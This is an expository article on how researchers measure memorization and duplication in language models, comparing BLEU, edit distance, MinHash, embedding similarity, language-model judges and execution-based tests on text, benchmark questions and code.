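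On the same sample, without the filter, the BLEU rule found up to twice as many memorized passages as exact matching. In another study, of Google's Gemma 3 models, approximate matching found roughly 24 times as many on average, so no fixed multiplier converts an exact rate into an approximate one. The difference may partly reflect the samples, since a model is most likely to reproduce passages perfectly when they have many duplicates, which leaves fewer for a looser rule to add.

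Later researchers kept the idea of approximate memorization more consistently than they kept the threshold. The Gemma 3 team, for example, used edit distance instead of BLEU. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) used both BLEU and edit similarity but reported averages without any threshold. For a small model trained on ten exact copies of each test passage, the average BLEU score was 0.175, with a standard deviation of 0.245. An average with that much spread can come from a few near-perfect copies among many failures, or from many weak resemblances. Reporting only averages avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold but doesn't show how many passages the model reproduced.

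### BLEU against a tolerance of five edits

Cooper and colleagues compared the BLEU threshold with a tolerance of five token edits. They took 6,152 overlapping passages from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, generated likely continuations with three sizes of Llama 2, and scored the same outputs under each rule. A passage counted as extractable under a rule if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing a continuation that met it.

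| Passages counted as extractable | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 23 (0.37%) | 47 (0.76%) | 624 (10.14%) |
| At most 5 token edits | 36 (0.59%) | 64 (1.04%) | 895 (14.55%) |
| BLEU of at least 0.75 | 41 (0.67%) | 71 (1.15%) | 1,012 (16.45%) |
| Found by both looser rules | 36 | 64 | 889 |
| Found by edit distance only | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Found by BLEU only | 5 | 7 | 123 |

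With the largest model, at least one of the two looser rules found 1,018 passages, and both rules found 889 of these. Cooper and colleagues read the outputs on which the rules disagreed and concluded that the disagreements were misses by one rule rather than false alarms by the other, whichever rule had found the passage.

The 123 passages that only BLEU found differed from the book in formatting, such as line breaks and punctuation style, which can change many tokens without changing the words. Some had an edit distance between 6 and 15, although the text was plainly the same. The 6 passages that only edit distance found came from unusual text, full of invented words and odd capitals, where a few small changes broke enough four-word runs to push BLEU below 0.75.

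The two rules mostly agree, partly because their thresholds are almost the same for scattered changes. In a passage of 50 words, the tolerance allows five edits, and five evenly spaced substitutions give a BLEU score between about 0.73 and 0.76, depending on where the first one falls. The thresholds differ more when the changes are clustered. Ten changed words in a row still give a BLEU score of 0.76, but they are twice as many edits as the tolerance allows.

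If Cooper and colleagues read the disagreements correctly, the best count for the largest model is all 1,018 passages, or 16.5%, and each rule alone undercounts. They also ran both rules on three chapters of a book that the models had not trained on, and neither rule flagged anything. That is good evidence against false alarms at these settings, but it comes from one children's book and one family of models, and the rules' results might differ more on computer code or legal boilerplate. A researcher who can run both rules can report both counts and read the passages where they differ, of which there were 129 in this study.

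### Searching a whole corpus

To compute any of these scores, a researcher needs to know which training text to compare with the output. Cooper and colleagues found a few outputs that did not match the expected continuation but closely matched a different passage in the same book. Catching such cases requires searching the whole corpus, which is usually far too large for comparing texts pair by pair.

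*The Nordic Pile* (2023), which describes a Scandinavian training corpus, explains an efficient way to find exact matches. The researcher joins all the documents into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in the sequence in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Identical passages end up next to each other in the list, so one pass finds every repeated run of 50 tokens.

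That method can't find near-duplicates, because one early change sends a passage to a different place in the alphabet. For those, most dataset builders use MinHash, Broder's method for estimating the Jaccard similarity of two documents. It works as follows:

1. List the shingles (overlapping runs of words) in each document.
2. Use a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each shingle into a number that looks random, and keep only the smallest number for each document.
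3. Repeat this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so that 100 numbers represent each document.
4. Compare the two lists of numbers. The share of positions where they agree is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

The estimate works because every shingle in the two documents combined is equally likely to receive the smallest number. The two minimums match only if that shingle occurs in both documents, so the probability of a match is the fraction of all the shingles that the documents share, which is their Jaccard similarity.

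This still leaves too many lists to compare. The usual shortcut divides each list into *b* bands of *r* numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on every number in at least one band. If their Jaccard similarity is *s*, the chance that the search finds them is

$$P(\text{found})=1-(1-s^{r})^{b}$$

With 20 bands of 5 numbers, the search finds a pair with a similarity of 0.8 more than 99.9% of the time. It finds a pair at 0.5 only 47% of the time, and a pair at 0.3 only 5% of the time. A researcher who later applies a lenient threshold of 0.3 to the results will miss most of the pairs just above it, because the search never returned them. The search settings therefore act as a second threshold, and papers may mention them only in passing.

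The Jaccard threshold can miss copies even when the search works perfectly. Suppose two 1,000-word documents share only a 200-word passage. With five-word shingles their similarity is 0.11, so a cut-off of 0.8 misses the copied passage. Scattered changes also lower the score quickly, as in the earlier 50-word example. In two otherwise identical 1,000-word documents, 23 well-spaced changes bring the similarity below 0.8.

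*DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes a project for comparing training sets, says that the notion of a duplicate "is poorly defined". It distinguishes exact copies, documents that differ only in a header or footer, and otherwise unique documents that share boilerplate. MinHash on whole documents can handle differences in headers and footers but is badly suited to shared boilerplate, which makes up only part of each document.

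A multilingual corpus called ROOTS shows how different the results can be. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) reports that SimHash, another method for comparing whole documents, identified about 0.7% of documents as near-duplicates. Because SimHash also produced false alarms among long documents, which tend to share vocabulary, the project instead searched documents of more than 6,000 characters for long shared passages. It found that on average 21.67% of the data, measured in bytes, was duplicated. The first percentage is a share of documents and the second a share of bytes, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who saw only the first might think the corpus had almost no repetition.

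Every method also has practical drawbacks. Zyphra, which built the Zyda corpus, says that a conventional MinHash index eventually needs too much memory, while Bloom filters are compact but produce false positives. Its newer tool still uses MinHash to identify matches but stores the index differently.

### Near-duplicates that stay in the training data

The near-duplicates that these searches miss also affect what a model memorizes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested how much a near-duplicate contributes to memorization compared with an exact copy. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and inserted each one into a public-domain book ten times, once unchanged and nine times with some tokens changed. They trained several small models further on these books and measured how well the models' probabilities distinguished the inserted passages from similar ones the models had not seen.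 Then they repeated the experiment with different numbers of exact copies to find how many gave the same result as the original and its nine altered versions.

Write *ν* for that equivalent number of exact copies. The contribution of a single near-duplicate is then

$$\rho=\frac{\nu-1}{10-1}$$

The formula subtracts 1 in both places because one of the ten copies was always exact. In one run, that copy and nine near-duplicates with 10 of their 100 tokens changed had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies, which gives *ρ* = 0.60. Across the four models tested, the average *ρ* was between 0.60 and 0.65. With half the tokens changed, *ρ* was still between 0.13 and 0.19.

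Shilov and colleagues call this "mosaic memory", because the model pieces a passage together from overlapping fragments. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens of the passage did surprisingly little damage, with *ρ* at 0.83. Reversing the relative order of 10% of token pairs did more harm, lowering *ρ* to about 0.53.

The usual search for exact repeats of 50 tokens can miss such near-duplicates entirely. In an earlier version of *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) changed four evenly spaced tokens in each copy of a passage. The longest run shared by two copies then averaged about 41 tokens, too short for the 50-token search to find. The model still memorized the passages almost as well as it memorized exact copies. Memorization was measured as the chance that a passage from the training data scores as more familiar than one the model never saw, where 0.5 is guesswork.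 This chance was 0.90 for ten exact copies, 0.86 for ten copies with the four changes, and 0.59 for a single copy.

Near-duplicates are also common in real training data. The 2024 study sampled 2,000 passages that each occurred between 32 and 1,024 times in the Pile. Almost 30% also had at least one copy with at most four of 100 tokens changed. For the 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already removed documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8. They chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times. On average, each had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing exact repeats of 50 tokens would still have left about 2,500 near-duplicates per passage within 20 edits.

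These numbers are estimates from a scan of 5% of the corpus, and passages that occur 1,000 times are not typical. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template, with a different name and a few different facts in each. Deleting all but one as near-duplicates would remove information that somebody might want the model to learn.

If researchers studying how repetition affects memorization count only exact repeats, a passage may seem to occur 32 times when the model has in effect been trained on it far more often. They then attribute memorization caused by near-duplicates to the exact repeats.

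Near-duplicates may also help explain why deduplication sometimes achieves little. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared Pythia models trained on the ordinary Pile with models trained on a deduplicated version. The 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 1.62% of sequences in the ordinary version, and deduplication lowered the rates only slightly. However, the models made one and a half passes over the deduplicated data, and training on some of it twice may have cancelled part of the benefit.

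Shared wording accounted for most of the effect in Shilov and colleagues' experiments. For passages paraphrased by other models, *ρ* was only 0.13 to 0.34, and it was highest for the paraphrases that kept the most of the original phrases. But the models they tested had at most 2.7 billion parameters. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more and more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. If so, a search based on wording will miss a growing share of the repetition that affects these models.

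## Comparing texts by their meaning

Suppose again that the training data contains "The ferry leaves the old harbour at nine", but this time the model writes "The boat departs from the historic port at 9 a.m." The sentences share only the words "the" and "at", so every measure of wording gives the pair a low score, although both have the same meaning. Researchers compare embeddings to find copies like this.

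### From a text to a similarity score

An embedding model is usually a language model that developers have trained further to compare texts. It converts a text, up to some maximum length, into a single list of numbers, typically hundreds or thousands of them. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase, along with texts that don't, adjusting the model until texts that belong together get similar lists. The choice of pairs matters, because a model trained to find relevant search results may give similar lists to two texts that only share a topic.

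The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_nv_n}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},\qquad \|u\|=\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+\dots+u_n^2}$$

In an invented example with only three numbers per text, the ferry sentence is (2, 1, 2), the boat sentence is (2, 2, 1) and a sentence about a bakery is (1, −2, 2). Each vector has length 3, so the score is the dot product divided by 3 × 3 = 9. The ferry and boat sentences score (4 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.89, and the ferry and bakery sentences score (2 − 2 + 4)/9 = 0.44.

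If the researcher first divides every embedding by its Euclidean length, the cosine of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A computer can then compare an output with the whole training set in one matrix multiplication. If the rows of a matrix *E* are the training embeddings and *q* is the output's embedding, the product *Eq* contains one score per training item, and the nearest item has the highest score.

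Making the embeddings takes the most computation, and Liu considers it too much for a training set of trillions of tokens. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. That text included the later training data of Olmo 3, an open model, but only 1% of its pretraining data.

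### Extracting training exercises from open models

After pretraining a model on general text, developers train it on smaller sets of questions and answers that teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. Companies often keep these sets secret. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much of this data people can extract from a model.

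Barbero and colleagues mainly studied OLMo 2 13B, whose developers have published the 939,000 examples they used at this stage. The prompt contained no question and led the model to make up its own question and answer. Barbero and colleagues embedded each output with Google's gemini-embedding-001 and looked for the nearest training example.

One output was a question about the value of *y* in (12)³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 = *y*. The training data contains the same question with the same correct answer, 5184, but four different wrong options. The pair scores 0.986 by embedding but only 0.699 by edit similarity. Another output was a question about whether it makes more sense to put out a fire with petrol or with water. The embedding search found a training example with the same two sentences, while the closest match by edit similarity was a question about putting an elephant on a cupboard.

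Barbero and colleagues first scored 100,000 outputs by edit similarity with a threshold of 0.9, and almost none counted as memorized. They then scored a million outputs by embedding similarity with a threshold of 0.95 and found far more memorized outputs. They estimate that string matching undercounts memorization at least tenfold.

They chose 0.95 by hand after reading examples, and thought no reasonable judge would dispute matches at that level. They concede that the choice affects the measured rate, and point out that string matching has the same weakness. The tenfold estimate therefore depends on two choices of threshold. A lower threshold for edit similarity or a higher one for embeddings would shrink the gap.

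The estimate also applies to only one way of comparing wording. In one pair, the model reproduced a question about a bank loan almost exactly, but the training example also had answer options and a worked solution, which lowered the edit similarity to 0.43. The two versions share a run of 18 identical words, which a search for shared passages could find if its minimum length were short enough.

### Copies or siblings

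Barbero and colleagues published example pairs at several scores, including these:

| Score | The model's output | Nearest training example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Price of a saree after discounts of 10% and 5% | The same question with mostly different answer options |
| 0.97 | Round four numbers to the nearest power of 2 | Nearly the same instructions with nine other numbers |
| 0.95 | Emily was 54 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her brother | Emily was 55 inches tall and grew 4 inches more than her sister |
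| 0.94 | How many people shared a pizza with 16 slices? | How many friends shared a pizza with 24 slices? |
| 0.90 | Cost of renting a car for a week, with mileage | Cost of renting a car for six days, with insurance and a repair |
| 0.85 | Number of days between two dates in a class project | Hours a professor needs to mark 12 projects |
| 0.80 | Who is the main character of a certain film? | Write a story about a character's self-discovery |
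| 0.75 | Which musical is "September Song" from? | Who wrote "Send in the Clowns"? |

A score of 0.85 doesn't mean that two texts are 85% the same. Even the average output scores close to the threshold. Barbero and colleagues generated 1,000 outputs with a minimal prompt and 1,000 with the fuller prompt they used elsewhere. The nearest training example scored 0.857 on average with the minimal prompt and 0.892 with the fuller one. Each output's score is the highest of 939,000, so two texts picked at random would score lower. Still, an ordinary output and a "memorized" one differ by only about 0.06, so a small change to the threshold could change the memorization rate a lot.

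The two exercises about Emily are siblings, meaning they follow one template with different details. Their answers are 60 and 61 inches. The two rounding exercises share a long paragraph of instructions but none of the numbers. Another output that scored 0.95 was a series of equations phrased like a training example, but every equation was different. A model that had learned these templates could write such exercises without having stored any particular one.

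Barbero and colleagues count siblings deliberately, because they define memorization to include patterns and templates. That definition fits a study of valuable training data, but most memorization rates count reproductions of specific texts. Part of the tenfold gap therefore comes from the broader definition.

A high score can be misleading even when judging a text's training value. In the saree example, the correct answer is 342, but the model chose the option 338 and then gave a calculation that came to 324. The output is a faulty exercise despite its score of 0.98.

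Comparing the model's outputs with data it never saw would help separate copies from siblings. Suppose a developer sets aside a random half of the exercises before training, and 12% of the trained model's outputs score at least 0.95 against the half it trained on, while 9% do against the other half. Then about three quarters of the apparent copies are no closer to the training data than a new exercise from the same templates would be. Barbero and colleagues report no such control. They did find that examples with many versions in the data were more likely to have a close match. Memorization would explain this, since repetition helps a model store a text, but so would siblings, since an output has more chances to match when its template has many versions in the data.

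*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses a different embedding model and acknowledges the same problem. It reports the share of outputs that score above 0.8 without being exact copies, but warns that this share can't distinguish leaked training data from legitimate similarity. When the researchers suppressed exact copying in one model, the share rose from 31% to 36%. Some of that rise may come from outputs that used to be exact copies.

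Some of Barbero and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on an embedding threshold. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by trial and error on maths problems, wrote out some of its training questions word for word. That training also made the text of some questions about a million times more probable under the model. Here too, a comparison with similar questions from outside the training data would show how much of the rise comes from learning the general style.

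They also trained a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 930,000 filtered outputs instead of the original examples. It nearly matched the original results on most of eight tests and beat them on school maths (78% against 74%), but it was much worse at following instructions (50% against 66%). The outputs are therefore useful to a rival whether they are copies or siblings. This supports the worry about losing valuable data more than it supports any particular memorization rate.

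### Reworded test questions

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If those questions are also in the training data, a high score may reflect recall instead of ability. Researchers call this overlap contamination, and developers try to remove it before training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of a family of open models, describes removing 197,149 matches from 88,625 documents after a search for shared runs of eight tokens. It also warns that the search can't find paraphrased or translated test questions.

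To look for those, a researcher has to decide when two questions are the same. Suppose a test asks what 12 pens cost if 3 pens cost €2. A training example that rewords this with the same numbers is clearly the same question, but one that asks about 15 pens is a less clear case. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) treats a version with changed numbers as a different problem. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a "semantic duplicate" if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, which seems to include the 15-pen version. Xin's stricter definition suits a developer who wants to keep legitimate practice material, while the broader one suits a researcher who doubts that a model can solve anything unlike its training data.

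Xin compared 1.67 million training problems from 16 open maths collections with 1,949 questions from six benchmarks, using the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Two reviewers judged 594 pairs without seeing the scores, and agreed on 89% of them before settling the rest. Xin then used these judgements to assess several rules for removing training problems. The accuracy figures below come from three collections that Xin kept apart for a final check:

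| Rule | Problems removed from all 16 collections | Flagged pairs that were genuine | Genuine pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82 | 100% | 7% |
| Exact match or overlapping wording | 1,021 | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.98 | 1,106 | 70% | 30% |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.95 | 1,491 | 82% | 63% |
| The same, or cosine of at least 0.90 | 2,720 | 67% | 88% |
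| The same, or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16,067 | 16% | 99% |
| Mainly the verdict of a language model | 1,314 | 98% | 98% |

The share of genuine pairs found counts only pairs that the initial search turned up, so the true share is probably lower. The reviewers also checked every match for a separate sample of 80 training problems. The 0.80 rule would have removed 59 of these problems, and 52 of those removals would have been wrong.

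Before looking at any judgements, Xin had set a target of 90% correct flags on the other 13 collections, and no cosine threshold met it. Embeddings caused only some of the false alarms, because every rule with a cosine threshold also flagged pairs with overlapping wording. On those 13 collections, only 18% of the flags from the wording rule alone were correct. At a cosine threshold of 0.98, the wording rule produced all the false alarms in the sample, while at 0.80 the embeddings produced most of them.

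The same threshold also worked very differently on the two groups of collections. Xin's figures imply that about a third of the pairs flagged only because their cosine reached 0.95 were genuine in the 13 collections, compared with about 97% in the other three. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they are a good reason not to borrow a threshold from another dataset, even with the same embedding model.

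Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings only to find candidates. They searched Olmo 3's data for matches to MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and to competition problems from the website CodeForces. A language model then judged the candidates, and a stronger model reviewed the pairs the first had flagged. Every MBPP task and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The best single standard method for removing test questions caught 6.5% of the pairs.

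These rates depend on how many candidates the researchers check. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the closest match, and for 76% when they checked the top 100 matches in each dataset. Checking more candidates finds more real duplicates but also creates more chances for error. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs would find at least one false duplicate for 63% of questions if it checked 100 such pairs for each. A stronger model's review reduces this risk, and simple tasks like flattening a list probably do occur throughout the data.

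They also tested whether such duplicates raise scores. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of the murder mysteries in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the half with no duplicates in the training data. In a more realistic test, with four duplicates of each mystery per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the half without duplicates was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates in all three models tested. The effect varied by benchmark, and reworded logic puzzles gave little or no benefit.

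Training on the most similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, which Spiesberger and colleagues take as evidence that similarity alone doesn't explain the gains. But the closest texts in Olmo's data had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 to any MuSR question, and none resembled a MuSR mystery, so the comparison provides little evidence about siblings.

Some developers now combine embeddings with a language-model judge too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, describes a search that uses both shared wording and embeddings, and notes that similar style can raise an embedding score. The judge then decides which candidates to remove. In a test on altered questions from two benchmarks, it identified 87.5% and 79.1% of them, with one false alarm. In the real training data, it classified only about 3% of the candidates as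 severe contamination. NVIDIA removed 20,671 examples, which matched 6% of the questions across 30 benchmarks.

*IronLLM* (2026) similarly uses a cosine above 0.8 only to select pairs, which a language model and then a person check. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses a different embedding model and automatically removes examples above 0.85. Xin's results suggest that the language-model judge is worth the extra work, at least for maths, where many different problems sound alike.

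### When to compare meaning

Embeddings suit valuable training data and test questions, where a reworded copy still matters, better than they suit phone numbers or copyrighted text.

Wording is also better evidence than meaning of where a text came from. Two good programmers could easily write solutions that mean the same thing, but they would be very unlikely to make the same typo. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a 2026 study of leaked test questions, gave models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next test questions in order and even reproduced the typo "examble". The study ignored differences in capitals and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. By this rule, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

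### Choosing an embedding model and checking its scale

Spiesberger and colleagues chose a model that ranked second on a public leaderboard for embeddings. A high ranking is a reasonable start, but the leaderboard covers many tasks, and a model that is good at finding texts on the same topic may still separate copies from siblings poorly. The researcher should also check that the model handles the languages and text lengths in the data.

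The score also depends on which parts of a text are embedded. Long instructions shared by two texts can dominate it, as in the rounding exercise. NVIDIA's pipeline partly avoids this by removing recurring template text and keeping only the problem statement.

A similarity threshold has no meaning apart from its embedding model. With the model that Spiesberger and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of candidate pairs below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60–85% of those above 0.8. Xin found that most pairs flagged at 0.80 were false alarms, and Barbero and colleagues give an example at 0.80 in which a film question is matched with a writing task. The studies define duplicates differently, which explains part of the contrast, but a threshold of 0.8 from one study can't safely be used in another.

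Public datasets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings can be used to roughly interpret a model's similarity scores. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) reports such a check for a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median human rating of 0.60 out of 1, which corresponds to sentences that are roughly equivalent but differ in important information.

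Scoring pairs from the data in question is more informative. A researcher can collect reformatted copies, paraphrases, siblings with changed numbers, texts on the same topic and unrelated texts, and compare the range of scores for each kind. If paraphrases score from 0.90 to 0.97 and siblings from 0.88 to 0.96, no threshold will separate them. In that case, the researcher can set a low threshold to collect candidates and leave the decision to a judge who reads both texts.

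## Comparing code by text, structure and behaviour

Unlike ordinary text, code can be run, so a researcher can give two functions the same inputs and check whether they do the same thing. This is useful because programmers can write the same rule in many ways, and a company with a secret pricing formula could lose as much from a rewritten copy as from an exact one.

Software engineers have compared code for decades, partly because a bug in one copied fragment may also exist in the other copies. They call the copies clones, but they have no agreed threshold either. *Clone Detection* (Koschke, 2007) quotes a definition of clones as code segments that are "similar according to some definition of similarity".

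### Four types of clone

Engineers usually sort clones into four types, following Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*. Suppose the training data contains this Python function, which charges a library user 20 cents for each day after the third that a book is late:

```python
def fine(days):
    total = 0
    for d in range(days):
        if d >= 3:
            total += 20
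    return total
```

A type 1 clone differs only in layout and comments:

```python
def fine(days):
    total = 0  # in cents
    for d in range(days):
        if d >= 3: total += 20

    return total
```

A type 2 clone also has different names:

```python
def fine(days):
    cents = 0
    for i in range(days):
        if i >= 3:
            cents += 20
    return cents
```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has changed, added or removed statements. This one caps the fine at 500 cents, so it gives a different answer once a book is more than 28 days late:

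```python
def fine(days):
    total = 0
    for d in range(days):
        if d >= 3:
            total += 20
    return min(total, 500)
```

A type 4 clone does the same thing with different code:

```python
def fine(days):
    return 20 * max(0, days - 3)
```

The table gives each version's BLEU score against the original. The score excludes the first line, comments and spacing, and each name, number and symbol counts as a word. The table also shows how often each version agrees with the original for 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 30 days.

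| Version | BLEU | Same result | Measures that suit this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | 1.00 | 10 of 10 | Exact match after removing comments and spacing |
| New names | 0.45 | 10 of 10 | Syntax tree or data flow, ignoring names |
| Added cap | 0.76 | 9 of 10 | BLEU, edit distance or syntax tree |
| New method | 0 | 10 of 10 | Embeddings, a language-model judge or running the code |

At the usual BLEU threshold of 0.75, the capped version counts as a copy but the renamed one doesn't, even though only the renamed one always calculates the same fine as the original.

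Structural measures handle renaming better. A parser can turn a function into a syntax tree, where the loop is a branch and the `if` statement is a smaller branch inside it. The researcher then counts how many branches the two trees share. Researchers can also compare data flow, which is where each value comes from. In the original function, the returned value depends on the starting value of 0 and the repeated addition of 20, whatever the variable's name is. CodeBLEU, a common measure for generated code, combines shared word sequences, branches and data flow into one score.

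The one-line version has no loop, so its tree and data flow also differ. An embedding model trained on code may still place it near the original, and a language model can judge whether the two functions follow the same rule. Running both functions is the most direct test, but the result depends on the inputs. If three of the ten inputs had been above 28 days, the capped version would have agreed on only seven. For 4.5 days, the original stops with an error while the one-line version returns 30.

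### A test for copied behaviour

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for cases where a model reproduces a training function's behaviour but not its text. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go from the training data of four open models. They then used a small language model to select only functions with logic that an owner might want to keep confidential, about 7–10% of those screened. The reported rates are therefore shares of this selected group, usually 5,000 functions per dataset, not of all code.

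The tested model received a prompt of up to 250 tokens, containing the function's first line and the code before it. The prompt left out the docstring, the comment that describes what the function does. The model then wrote the rest of the function by greedy decoding.

A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, designed ten inputs for each function, with instructions not to look at the model's version while doing so. Real functions often need a database, a website or a file, so the agent also built stand-ins for these. It ran both functions and compared everything an observer could see, including returned values, errors, printed text, changed data and calls to other services. Behavioural similarity is the share of inputs on which all of this agrees:

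$$\text{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x,x^{*})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{Exec}(x,I_k)=\text{Exec}(x^{*},I_k)\big]$$

Here *x* is the training function, *x*\* is the model's version, and *N* is the number of inputs. *I*<sub>k</sub> is one input together with any files and settings the function needs, and Exec is everything observed when the function runs. The expression after the sum is 1 if the two runs agree and 0 if they don't.

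A result counted only if the training function ran without errors on at least eight inputs, produced at least two different outputs, and executed at least 80% of its lines. The agent met these conditions for about 90% of functions, or 80% in Rust. The same model without an agent, given one chance to correct its setup, met them for only 12.8% of one set of Python functions.

A function counts as memorized in behaviour only if it meets three conditions:

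- The tested model's version has a behavioural similarity of at least 0.8.
- Its BLEU score against the training function is below 0.75, Ippolito and colleagues' threshold.
- A reference model, given the same prompt, has a behavioural similarity below 0.8.

The reference model should be as similar as possible to the tested model but not trained on the tested functions. Training a new one would cost too much, so Meeus and colleagues used earlier versions of the same models. For Olmo 3, they compared the model before and after a later stage of training that included the tested functions. The reference for another model, StarCoder, had already been trained on the same Python code, so that comparison shows only the effect of further training. Some of Olmo's test code also appeared in its earlier training data.

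In one example, the training function calculates sales commissions for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv. Olmo 3 32B reproduced the table of rates in differently structured code, with a BLEU score of 0.26 and a behavioural similarity of 0.8. Its version differed mainly in returning zero for an unknown city, where the original raises an error. The reference model's version used New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its output matched the original's on no inputs. A model probably could not have guessed the commission rates for three Bulgarian cities from a function name.

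### What text and behaviour each miss

Meeus and colleagues found that models memorized 0.3–3.4% of the selected functions in behaviour only, depending on the model and programming language. The rate was 1.0–3.4% for Olmo 3 32B, 0.7–2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.3–0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. By comparison, models memorized 0.3–1.0% of functions nearly word for word, excluding those that the reference model also reproduced.

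For Olmo 3 32B, BLEU missed 92.2% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions that BLEU flagged did not behave like the original. These percentages imply that the behaviour test flagged about four times as many functions as BLEU did.

Some of the copies that BLEU missed were also close in text. StarCoder reproduced a function that turns a password into an encryption key, including its settings and a fixed string. Meeus and colleagues describe the differences as marginal, but the pair scored only 0.23 on BLEU, compared with 0.82 on a measure based on syntax trees. The figure of 92.2% therefore partly reflects BLEU's weakness on code, and "behaviour only" can include functions that a better measure of text or structure would catch.

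The behaviour test can also miss obvious copying. One training function requested book ratings from Goodreads using a secret key written into the code. Olmo 3 32B reproduced the request almost exactly, with a BLEU score of 0.88, but put a variable name where the key had been. Every run differed from the original, so the behavioural similarity was 0. That difference is essential to someone worried about a leaked key, but it is poor evidence that the model hadn't memorized the function.

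Meeus and colleagues also varied the behaviour threshold for Olmo 3 32B. At each threshold and for each set of code, the tested model matched a larger share of functions than its reference did. Both shares levelled off at higher thresholds, and they chose 0.8 because the results were stable there and it still allowed small differences. With ten valid inputs, this threshold allows two disagreements, but with eight it allows only one, because six matches out of eight is 0.75, which is below 0.8.

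A very low threshold would raise the count considerably. In CraneCode, one of the Python datasets, 18.0% of the functions agreed with the original on at least one input, compared with 1.97% at the 0.8 threshold. Some of that agreement may reflect a real leak of part of the logic, but two unrelated functions can also agree because both return zero or raise an error for an empty input.

The choice of agent also adds some uncertainty. Scores from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex correlated at 0.79, which Meeus and colleagues consider strong, given how freely each agent could design its tests. However, a correlation doesn't show how often two agents put the same function on the same side of the threshold.

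### A cheaper judge

Running the agent took two to five minutes per function on average, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster substitute. They treated the agent's results as correct and set each measure's threshold so that the measure flagged 1% of the CraneCode functions that did not match in behaviour.

| Measure | Matches found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% |
| CodeBLEU | 34% |
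| Embeddings, four models | 27–30% |
| Language-model judges, six setups | 37–68% |

The best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when asked whether the functions would give the same outputs and follow the same logic. It found 68% of the matching functions, but there were only 89, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 58% to 78%. With a different prompt, the same model found only 37%. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, found 60% of the CraneCode matches with its best prompt, but only 26–41% in the other five datasets.

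Because real matches are so rare, even a 1% false positive rate also makes a large share of the flags wrong. Among the 4,510 CraneCode functions with usable results, the best judge would find about 61 of the 89 matches and wrongly flag about 44 other functions, so more than 40% of its flags would be wrong. It would work well for choosing which functions to run, but less well for reporting a memorization rate.

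### Few natural solutions, or a better programmer

Two functions may behave alike because the task leaves little choice. GitHub, for example, suggests testing Copilot's matching feature with FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise about multiples of 3 and 5, because the usual solution matches public code. Such a match doesn't show that the model copied a particular programmer.

Meeus and colleagues reply that they kept only functions with specific logic and required the reference model to fail. The commission rates are a good example of why this helps. But their filter let through some well-known exercises, even though its instructions excluded coursework and coding puzzles. One published example, an exercise from the practice site CodingBat, decides whether a driver gets a speeding ticket, with an allowance of 5 on birthdays. Another searches for hashes that begin with five zeros, as in a 2016 Advent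 of Code puzzle.

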